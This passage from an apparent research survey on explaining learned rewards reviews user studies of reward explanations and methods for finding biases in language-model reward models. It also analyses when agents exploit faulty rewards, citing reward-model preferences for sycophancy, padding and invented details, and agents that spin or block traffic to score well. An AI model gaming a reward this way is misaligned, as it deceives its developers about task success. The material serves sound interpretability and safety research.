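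The thesis also tested the four measures of understanding in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found two components. One reflects how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other reflects how closely their intended behaviour matches. A reader can therefore know what a reward contains and still be poor at working out what to do under it, so testing one kind of understanding can't replace testing the other.

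### Predicting behaviour from a stated reward

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people with no AI expertise could write objectives to produce a target behaviour and predict what behaviour would follow from a given objective. Some objectives were goals, which list facts that must be true at the end, and others were rewards, which give a number to each combination of a fact and an action.

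In the paper, predicting behaviour means saying whether an optimal agent could produce a particular sequence of states and actions, given the starting state, what every action does, and the objective. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for leaving a room with a key and nothing otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. A route with a three-step delay is worth 7.29 and one with a five-step delay is worth 5.90, so only the shorter route could be optimal. Some objectives allow several optimal sequences, which the paper calls underspecification. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and no prediction is possible.

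Participants in a study by Rani and colleagues interpreted goals and rewards about equally well, although they strongly preferred goals. Rani and colleagues had expected them to interpret goals more accurately. The result is encouraging for rewards that people can read in full, such as small reward trees, though equal performance doesn't mean that the predictions were accurate. The tasks were also simple, with actions that always had the same effect.

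An optimal agent is also easier to reason about than a trained one. The car with the eight-leaf reward tree could have earned more reward by driving to its goal, but it ended up facing away instead. A reader who correctly worked out the optimal behaviour from the tree would have expected the car to reach the goal.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Other experiments have tested explanations of trained agents rather than of learned rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) recruited 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at each decision. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score.

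Reward bars come from reward decomposition, which divides the reward into named types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. For each type $c$, the agent learns a separate function $Q_c(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward of that type after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum,

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

and each bar shows one term. If attacking a fort has bars of +60 for enemy damage and −20 for friendly damage, its total is 40, and a person can compare both parts with those of another attack.

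At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it or any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group ($p=0.005$). Scores also differed significantly between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who had not ($p=0.012$), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold ($p=0.086$).

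The predictions were less encouraging, as accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly predicted an attack by assuming that the agent would choose the enemy with the lowest health, while participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. Participants with both explanations also took longer than expected from the separate delays caused by maps and bars, and accounted for 63% of the cases where someone ran out of time. On four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

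The reward bars also helped some people find a fault. The bars often showed a large expected loss from damage to friendly forts even when the agent was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars. The training algorithm, SARSA, caused the fault because it estimates future rewards on the assumption that the agent will keep making random exploratory moves. Some of those moves hit friendly units during training, but the finished agent no longer explored at random.

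This fault was in the agent's estimates of future reward, while the reward was as the researchers intended. If the reward had been learned, an analyst would have needed to check its outputs separately to tell a bad reward from a bad estimate. Bars also require a reward that comes in named parts, whereas a typical reward network returns a single number. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about reward explanations. It still suggests that researchers should test readers' descriptions and predictions separately, because the same explanation can improve one and harm the other.

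### Adding a summary of behaviour

Anyone who explains an agent's single decisions must choose which decisions to explain. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, with 133 people recruited online and three agents that played Pacman. One agent trained on the normal score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

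Each participant saw short videos built around five states from each agent's play. For half of the participants, the researchers sampled these states at random, so common situations were more likely to appear. For the other half, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected varied states in which the agent's estimated returns differed widely between actions. Some participants in each half also saw saliency maps over the videos. The videos served as a global explanation of the agent's strategy and the maps as a local one.

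People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered most to each agent. They were also better at choosing the stronger of two agents when neither group had saliency maps. Adding the maps made no significant difference, although people who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states tended to describe the agents' strategies better. Most participants didn't mention using the maps when they justified their answers. One was unsure whether an agent that looked around the board was better than one that focused on a small area.

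Participants were learning about policies whose rewards the researchers had set, but the finding about states probably applies to reward explanations too. Wehner and colleagues also found that the choice of examples affected what their stand-in learned. But the best states for explaining a policy may not be the best for explaining a reward. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV relies on a trained agent's estimates of future reward, so it could miss states where the reward is wrong if the agent has never valued them.

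*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Participants judged which of two things an agent gave more weight, or whether it weighted them equally, which was closer to reading a reward. After screening, 127 people answered for agents driving on a highway and 159 for agents playing Pacman. The driving agents had different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right.

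Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments, however the researchers selected the states. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS states improved accuracy in Pacman but not on the highway. Adding HIGHLIGHTS states to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though the combination seemed to help when two preferences were close. The table gives the share of correct answers for two agents with close preferences. "Fast and Furious" received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, while the "Blue Ghost" agent valued ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills.

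| What participants saw | Fast and Furious | Blue Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of frequent states | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Videos of HIGHLIGHTS states | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Frequent states with reward bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give a score of 0.33. Only the groups shown reward bars scored higher than this for the Fast and Furious agent, and no group did for the Blue Ghost agent. The confidence intervals of the two groups shown bars overlap for both agents, so the evidence that combining the explanations helps is tentative.

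The task favoured reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pacman, the researchers decided each agent's preferences from its actions and its estimated future rewards, and the bars display those same estimates. Participants who had the bars saw still images, while those without them watched videos, so the format may account for some of the difference between the groups.

A list of rewards would not have been enough to predict the Pacman agents' behaviour. An ordinary pill earned 1, a power pill 5, and a ghost between 20 and 160, yet the agent trained on these rewards without further weighting mainly pursued ordinary pills because the maze contains so many. A person given only the rewards might expect it to hunt ghosts. A reader also needs to know how often each reward is available and how hard it is to collect.

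Participants' own ratings did not reflect how much the bars helped. In the highway environment, confidence and satisfaction were similar in all four groups. In Pacman, the two groups with bars were significantly more accurate than the group that watched videos of HIGHLIGHTS states, but all three groups gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7.

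## Reward models for language models: from single edits to lists of biases

Reward bars require a reward with named parts, but a reward model gives a whole text a single score, and a text has no obvious list of parts. Researchers therefore describe responses by attributes such as length, tone or correctness. They ask a second language model to rewrite a response so that one attribute changes, then compare the scores. Each rewrite is a counterfactual edit that supports a claim about one response. Describing the whole reward model requires many rewrites and a rule for combining their results, which can hide faults that single edits reveal.

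### Fifteen preset attributes

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's comparisons between pairs of responses, because a score has no clear meaning on its own. Let $y_+$ be the response with the higher reward and $y_-$ the one with the lower. For each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the words relevant to the attribute and rewrites the text around them to make $y_+$ worse or $y_-$ better. An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the order of the two responses and a semifactual if it doesn't.

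Suppose $y_+$ scores 3 and $y_-$ scores 1. A vaguer version of $y_+$ scores 2, and a version that encourages cheating scores 0. Only the cheating edit reverses the preference, so harmlessness counts as strongly relevant to this comparison and helpfulness as weakly relevant.

To get a global account, the researchers calculated a preference flip rate for each attribute, which is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the model's preference. They tested three small open reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, on comparisons from three datasets. On a dataset about harmless responses, one model ranked the attributes very differently from the other two when the edits made $y_+$ worse. Its rank correlations with the other two were 0.16 and 0.10, compared with 0.68 between those two. The flip rate reflected a real difference between the models, since this one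 was especially sensitive to harmlessness and was the only one trained on that dataset.

The rate also depends on how close the two responses' original scores were. If $y_-$ had scored 2.5 in the example above, the vaguer version would have reversed the preference too, although the reward model would be no more sensitive to vagueness. Preferences between long responses are also harder to reverse. The edits produced counterfactuals for both responses in 80% of comparisons from a dataset of short helpful answers, but in only 33% from HelpSteer2, where the responses are much longer.

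A comparison about betting on dog fights shows a more serious problem. The reward model correctly preferred a response that avoided the question, but it gave that response a higher reward when the rewriter made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. An edit that raises the reward of the preferred response $y_+$ can't reverse the preference, so the flip rate counts these faults as insensitivity. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their semifactuals combine different cases. They also found that two 8-billion-parameter reward models preferred disrespectful edits.

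The researchers chose the dog-fight comparison because its local ranking of attributes was among the closest to the global ranking. Examples chosen this way are useful illustrations, but they can't show how often local and global accounts disagree. The researchers only scored responses and did not train a language model on any of the rewards.

### Rewriting twice

Averaging the signed change in reward would keep the information that the flip rate loses. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) estimate this average for one attribute at a time in *RATE*. Their main concern is that the language model rewriting the text changes more than it should. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

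Whether a film review starts with a vowel should have no effect, so they used this attribute to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table follows one review, which originally began with a misspelled "It was great".

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | no | no | −5.6 |
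| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel costs 2.0, but the typos caused that difference. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct answer of 0. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$\delta=R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr),$$

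where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ is a rewrite with it. For a response that lacks the attribute, the order of the rewrites is reversed. Averaging $\delta$ over many responses gives the effect of the attribute. When the researchers increased the share of typos, estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double rewrite stayed close to it.

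The paper proves that the double rewrite is correct on average under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of the attribute. A request for a longer answer might break the first condition by adding bullet points that a request for a shorter answer would remove. The difference between the two rewrites would then include the effect of the bullet points. The second condition rules out interactions like the one in the steering reward.

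On several leading reward models, the double rewrite found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Later, however, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also reports that preference models favoured the more verbose of two responses 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time.

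These findings may be compatible, because "length" can mean different things. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lengthens answers with redundant phrases, whereas a rewriter asked for a longer answer might add useful detail. The 60.1% preference is also modest. The paper compares a base response with one altered copy, so side effects of the alteration could contribute to the result.

The double rewrite costs about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, which is cheap enough for routine use. But Reber and colleagues did not train a language model on the rewards, and they caution that it is unclear how an attribute's effect on the reward affects the behaviour of a model trained on that reward.

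### Mechanisms that pass in both directions

Preset attributes can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose its own explanations, which they call mechanisms. A mechanism is a short description of something the higher-scoring response does, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". The training has four steps:

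1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller language model learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model, now the explainer, proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. A rewriter adds each mechanism to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores the results.
4. Further training makes the explainer favour mechanisms that passed both tests over those that did not.

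If $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scoring responses, a mechanism $m$ passes when

$$r(y^L_{+m})-r(y^L)>0\quad\text{and}\quad r(y^H_{-m})-r(y^H)<0.$$

For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the proposed mechanism is that the better response answers directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. In the better response, the rewriter moved the statement that cattle cannot fly from the beginning to the end, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The mechanism passes both tests, but the second is better evidence because the first also added a clear, correct answer to a response that had contradicted itself about whether cattle can fly.

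He and colleagues rewrite each response only once, but requiring both tests partly protects against side effects. If the rewriter always fixed typos, the adding test would be easier to pass and the removing test harder. The protection is incomplete because a better response without typos would gain nothing from these fixes.

The table gives results for the reward model FsfairX on 300 pairs that the explainer had not seen, with three mechanisms per pair. The last column gives results for a test in which another language model uses a mechanism to predict which response has the higher reward.

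| Source of the mechanisms | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Best explainer, before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Best explainer, after training on test results | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

Even the best explainer fails at least one test for about half of its mechanisms, so an analyst should treat its output as candidates to test. Preset attributes passed the adding test only 27% of the time, well below the 50% that random changes in reward would give, so not every failure is a case where the reward moved the wrong way. In many failures, the rewriter probably could not make a suitable edit, or the attribute did not distinguish the two responses.

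The gap between 92% and 48% also shows that a mechanism can correctly describe how the better response differs from the worse one without being the reason for its higher reward. Anyone who judged explanations by whether they fit the responses would accept many that fail when someone makes the edit.

The test is also easy to pass, since any change in the right direction counts, however small. One prompt is a question about whether a MacBook has three legs or four. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to the weaker response raised its reward by 5.73, while removing the description from the better response lowered that response's reward by 0.69. Both edits support the mechanism, but the first effect is about eight times as large as the second. As with the lamp reward, the effect of a change depends on the starting point.

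The explainer did worse on the other two reward models, where its best versions passed both tests for 45% and 41% of mechanisms. On RM-Mistral, three training runs of one version scored between 42.9% and 44.5%, about six percentage points above GPT-4o.

### From local mechanisms to a list of biases

To describe RM-Mistral as a whole, He and colleagues generated mechanisms for 100 new pairs and grouped those with similar meanings. One language model summarised each group, and another merged the summaries and removed any that were too specific. The 15 global mechanisms that remained include answering plainly without unnecessary commentary, organising information under headings or in lists, and using a friendly tone.

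According to the list, the reward model also favours broader background beyond the question, which seems to conflict with its preference for plain answers. Both could be true for different prompts, but the merged descriptions don't specify when each preference applies or how much it affects the score. A reader therefore can't use them to predict whether a new response that is brief will score higher than one that adds background. The paper also doesn't describe removing failed mechanisms before the grouping, although more than half of the mechanisms for this reward model fail at least one test.

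He and colleagues used a stricter procedure to look for biases. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with people about the pair. For RM-Mistral, merging the remaining mechanisms produced six suspected biases:

- padding a response with explanation that adds little
- using formal or technical language to seem expert
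- repeating the user's own context back to them
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- using more definite wording than the evidence supports
- adding precise uncertainty ranges to seem credible

Definite wording and uncertainty ranges pull in different directions, so this list also needs conditions that it doesn't give.

Fifty pairs are enough to find common biases but not rare ones. A bias that appears in 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of being absent from all 50. Requiring disagreement narrows the search further. If the longer response was also better in every sampled pair, a reward model that scored responses only by length would match people's preferences every time, and the procedure would miss the bias. The brake light caused the same problem in the recorded drives, where the wrong cue always accompanied the right one.

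### Retraining against the biases

The researchers then tried to remove the biases they had found in each reward model. They took pairs of responses that people had compared and rewrote the worse response in each pair to include one of the suspected biases. After checking that the other response was still better, they trained the reward model to prefer it. They mixed these targeted pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a control version on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, a benchmark for behaviour related to exploiting reward models.

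| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted data | Advantage of targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 3.1 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 2.5 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

FsfairX gained 7.6 points, 4.6 of them from ordinary data alone. RM-Mistral gained more, 8.5 points, but a smaller share came from targeted data. Skywork gained only about one point. Ordinary data produced more than half of the gain for all three models, and only the rest, shown in the final column, can be credited to the explanations.

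Much of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral came from the benchmark's off-topic category. RM-Mistral's score there rose from 47.4 to 69.5 with ordinary data and to 74.3 with targeted data. On JudgeBench, which tests general ability to judge responses, the targeted version of FsfairX gained 1.7 points, while RM-Mistral lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4.

These results come entirely from benchmarks. He and colleagues did not train language models on the old and corrected rewards to see whether the correction improved their responses. A model trained on a corrected reward might exploit another weakness in it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias redirects optimization pressure.

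Other methods change the reward model without retraining all of it. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the final linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. It first learns which attributes the score is sensitive to. For each new dataset, it ranks those attributes by their influence and corrects the relevant ones, so the list of biases can change with the data. Across five reward models, one version improved scores on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. But Fein and colleagues distinguish reward model failures that respond to linear changes from those that resist them. They also report newer biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of answers.

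### Searching one topic at a time

A global search can begin with a kind of request instead of a pair of responses. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, wrote descriptions of 20 topics and had language models generate user prompts for each. For an attribute $A$, they compare responses that differ mainly in whether they have it, and calculate

$$R(A)=\mathbb E\bigl[R(x,y_{A=1})-R(x,y_{A=0})\bigr],$$

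the average change in reward. $J(A)$ is the share of the same pairs in which a judge prefers the response with the attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge doesn't. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for people.

The search starts with a language model, which is given sampled responses and their rewards and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores. The researchers measure $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for each attribute, keep the most promising ones, and ask a language model for variations on them. After several rounds, they check the remaining attributes on new prompts, using three different rewriters so that one rewriter's quirks are less likely to produce a false result.

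They applied this search to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 held up on a final set of prompts for both the reward model and the judge. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured responses describing the mistakes that get people caught. When users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, it favoured responses that called their vigilance responsible scepticism.

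The strangest bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The table follows the search that led to it.

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Share preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

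The search took this path because one sampled response happened to contain a typo. It reached the bias through two attributes that the reward model penalized, and a person listing attributes in advance would be unlikely to include it. But because the discovery depended on one typo, another run could miss it. The 13 topics without candidates may still contain biases, particularly since the researchers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms. They did test whether the search could recover biases they had planted.

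In the same study, putting a response into a list changed its reward by an average of only 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 for requests for how-to guides. An analyst with only the global average would conclude that lists had almost no effect on reward, even though a language model that mostly answered how-to questions would be strongly rewarded for using them.

Wang and colleagues also tested answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding specific invented details raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. They speculate that such a preference could help explain earlier findings that training on human feedback makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. They did not train a language model to test this. They aimed to find biases before anyone optimises a language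 model, so they scored sampled and rewritten responses.

A policy also has to produce a behaviour before it can learn that the behaviour is rewarded. Language models often invent details, so training could easily reinforce that habit. They seldom put three spaces between words, so a policy might never discover the reward model's bias towards this.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A sample of responses doesn't show how a reward model would score the responses left out. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by limiting responses to a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes, which is often a word or part of one. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in their vocabularies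 as an answer. Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the size of its vocabulary.

In one of the smallest models, "LOVE" ranked first with a reward of 4.56. The lowest-ranked tokens, with rewards around −9, included slurs and words for atrocities, but also "pathologist". Several of the models' faults appeared only when the researchers looked at whole rankings. Models with similar training objectives ranked the tokens very differently, and they overvalued common tokens. They also systematically gave low rewards to references to some identity groups, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this, since such references often occur in hateful text.

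The ranking covers every one-token answer, so it needs no surrogate and has perfect fidelity on those answers. It is still local to the prompt. For example, the models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this. A list of 128,000 scores is also too long to serve as an explanation, so someone has to summarise it, usually by reading the top and bottom entries, as Kalra and Brown did with sorted game states.

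A complete search quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that changes a string one token at a time to raise or lower its score. Unlike most of the rewriting studies, this method selects responses by their reward, and it confirmed similar biases in longer sequences. But it can reach strings that no language model would write, so it doesn't show what a trained policy would do.

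The differences between models seem to begin before reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that they differ along several dimensions of human value. Developers build reward models from existing language models, and the paper argues that the reward models inherit representations that shape their judgements. The paper investigates this by combining the search over tokens with controlled experiments in training reward models. An analyst who looks only at the human comparisons used in reward training could therefore miss part of the cause of these differences.

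### Features inside the network

Most of the methods above use only the reward model's input text and output score. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's internal activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

*SAFER* (2025) uses this approach to study safety. It runs preferred and rejected responses through a reward model and selects the features whose activation differs most between them. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and *SAFER* keeps only those rated 5, the maximum. The selection starts from individual pairs but produces one list of features for the whole model.

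A difference in activation shows only that a feature is correlated with the preferred responses. *SAFER* therefore uses the features to decide which preference data to corrupt or clean. If the features capture what the reward model learns about safety, changing those examples should change its judgements about safety more than changing other examples would. This tests how the training data affects the reward model, but not how the reward model affects a policy.

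Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. According to He and colleagues, this line of work identifies interpretable features within reward models and uses them to study preferences.

A feature list may be far from complete, even though the autoencoder processes every input. The forum post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* reports that its search did not find all the features relevant to the reward. Its author considered it unlikely that his version of the method could find spurious features across a large dataset without guidance. A commenter questioned how well the approach compared with looking at responses the model likes and working out which spurious features they share. That simpler method is a fair baseline, since Wang and colleagues begin their search in much the same way.

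### Do the biases grow under optimization?

Researchers have seen language models become sycophantic, long-winded or misleadingly convincing after training on reward models, but in those cases people noticed the behaviour first and looked for the cause in the reward model later. Cases where an explanation first identifies an unknown bias, and someone then watches it grow as a language model trains on the reward, are much harder to find.

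*Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies how training on human feedback can end up optimising unwanted biases, such as a preference for responses containing the word "AI". To check the reward model for this bias, the researchers generated two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without. Responses with the word had an average reward of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the others, and won 76.9% of the comparisons. The test confirmed a bias the researchers already suspected rather than discovering a new one.

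A simple calculation shows how selection could amplify such a preference. Suppose half of a language model's responses contain "AI", and a developer samples two responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the higher reward. A quarter of the time both contain the word, and half the time only one does. If that one wins 76.9% of the time, the share of kept responses with the word is

$$0.25+0.5\times0.769\approx0.63.$$

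One round of selection would raise the share from 50% to 63%. Training on the kept responses and repeating the process would raise it further. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because two independent responses differ in many ways besides one word, and those differences also affect the reward.

The bias was also specific to the reward model. Four external reward models, given the same pairs, more often scored the responses without "AI" higher. A developer who tested only those models would have had no reason to expect the word to spread.

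## From an explanation of the reward to a prediction of exploitation

An analyst who has found a fault in a learned reward still has to work out whether an agent will act on it. Exploitation requires four things:

1. The agent can reach states where the reward is wrong.
2. Over a whole episode, going there earns more learned reward than doing the job.
3. The extra reward does not come from shaping or another change that leaves the best policy alone.
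4. The training algorithm finds the behaviour.

If the analyst sums rewards over complete episodes, the third condition follows from the second, because shaping cancels out of the total. The third condition still needs separate attention because most explanations describe single steps, where a shaping term looks just like a real incentive.

The lamp reward is 1 for finished work and 2 for a lamp shining on the sensor. The first condition fails if the room has no lamp. For the second, suppose an episode lasts ten steps, the agent can do a tenth of the work per step, and it has to hold the lamp in place. The agent then earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5 by working. If fetching the lamp takes four steps, the agent earns 2 on each of the remaining six, for a total of 12. If fetching it takes eight steps, the total is 4, so an agent that maximises its reward will do the work.

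The lamp also meets the third condition, because the reward function adds 2 on every step that the lamp stays on. Suppose it instead added 2 when the lamp turned on and subtracted 2 when the lamp turned off or the episode ended. An explanation of the step when the lamp turned on would look just as alarming, but the agent would gain nothing overall.

The fourth condition depends on luck and on the length of training. If reaching the lamp takes four particular actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, an agent acting at random succeeds on average once in 256 attempts. It has about an 8% chance of finding the lamp in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 1,000. Extra light earns nothing below a brightness of 0.9, so the reward doesn't guide the agent toward the lamp.

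Among the earlier cases, the fault in the CoinFlipGoal network failed the first condition because no action could delete a goal. In Beam Rider, the traces did not show whether the second condition was met. The car that ended up facing away from its goal never found the behaviour that its reward tree rewarded most.

### Agreement on familiar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how far a reward's accuracy on familiar states protects against exploitation. They start from a base policy, such as the one that generated the training data. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time a policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $J(\pi,R)$ be its average reward per step under the same discounting. The learned reward $\tilde R$ has correlation $r>0$ with the true reward $R$ over the base policy's states and actions.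 They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the base policy.

They prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}-1$ over the new policy's visits, so it grows as the agent spends more time in states that used to be rare. The theorem has a coverage condition: the base policy must sometimes visit every state and take every action there that the new policy does.

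For the lamp reward, suppose the amount of work done is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data, except that one state in a thousand has the lamp on and no work done. The learned and true rewards then have a correlation of 0.976, which most developers would welcome. If an agent spends all its time with the lamp on, $\chi^2$ is 999. The learned reward rises by 5.1 standard deviations, but the square root is 6.8, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 1.74 standard deviations. It actually falls by 1.73, from about 0.5 to 0. If the lamp were never on in the data, the correlation would be perfect, but the coverage condition would fail and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

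Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in all five of their settings. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving, so it seems a reasonable reward. Agents trained on it blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

A tree surrogate has the same weakness. The formula still holds if the tree takes the place of the true reward and the network takes the place of the learned one. Suppose their correlation on the training data is 0.99, and an agent spends all its time in states that made up 1% of that data. The square root is then 1.4, so the agent would have to raise the network's reward by more than 1.4 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the tree's reward. If those states were missing from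 the data, the tree's fidelity there could be anything. Local explanations taken from training states provide no better coverage, and they usually come without a value for $r$.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for $\chi^2$ from the reward during training. In the traffic simulator, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward to −1,150, better than the base policy. Such a penalty would also help an analyst, because it keeps the agent near states that the explanations covered. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robot tasks, but the agent exploited the penalty as well. The results may differ because Tien and colleagues estimated the distance from familiar states with a network that stayed fixed during training, while Laidlaw and colleagues kept updating theirs.

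### More accurate rewards with worse policies

The rewards that Tien and colleagues learned for reaching, feeding and scratching passed their tests but produced poor policies, and more data helped little. In the reaching task, the success rate rose from 4% with 780 comparisons to only 10% with 52,326. When the researchers varied the kinds of mistakes in the labels, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5%.

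To see where the rewards went wrong, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring potential shaping and scale. The distance depends on which states the analyst uses for the comparison. The table gives the distance between each learned reward and the true one.

| Learned reward | Distance on states used to learn the reward | Distance on states seen while training the policy |
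|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, labels without mistakes | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, labels with random mistakes | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both pairs, the reward that was closer to the truth on familiar states was further from it on the states the agent later visited. The differences for feeding are small, but their direction agrees with the theorem.

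Even comparing behaviors close to an exploit can give false reassurance. In the reaching task, the learned reward correctly ranked an arm that folded up below one that touched the target, but ranked one that folded up and spun far above both. An analyst who explained the reward for the folded arm would have had little reason to suspect the spin. In the scratching task, the gradient maps showed strong positive gradients for movements of two arm joints, and the trained robot flailed near the itch by turning the last section of its arm in a circle.

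Some faults can't appear in any list of what the reward responds to. In one version of the feeding task, the researchers hid all information about the food from the reward network. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had this information. A tree or a saliency map for this reward would show only the inputs the network received, so the reader would have to notice that food was missing.

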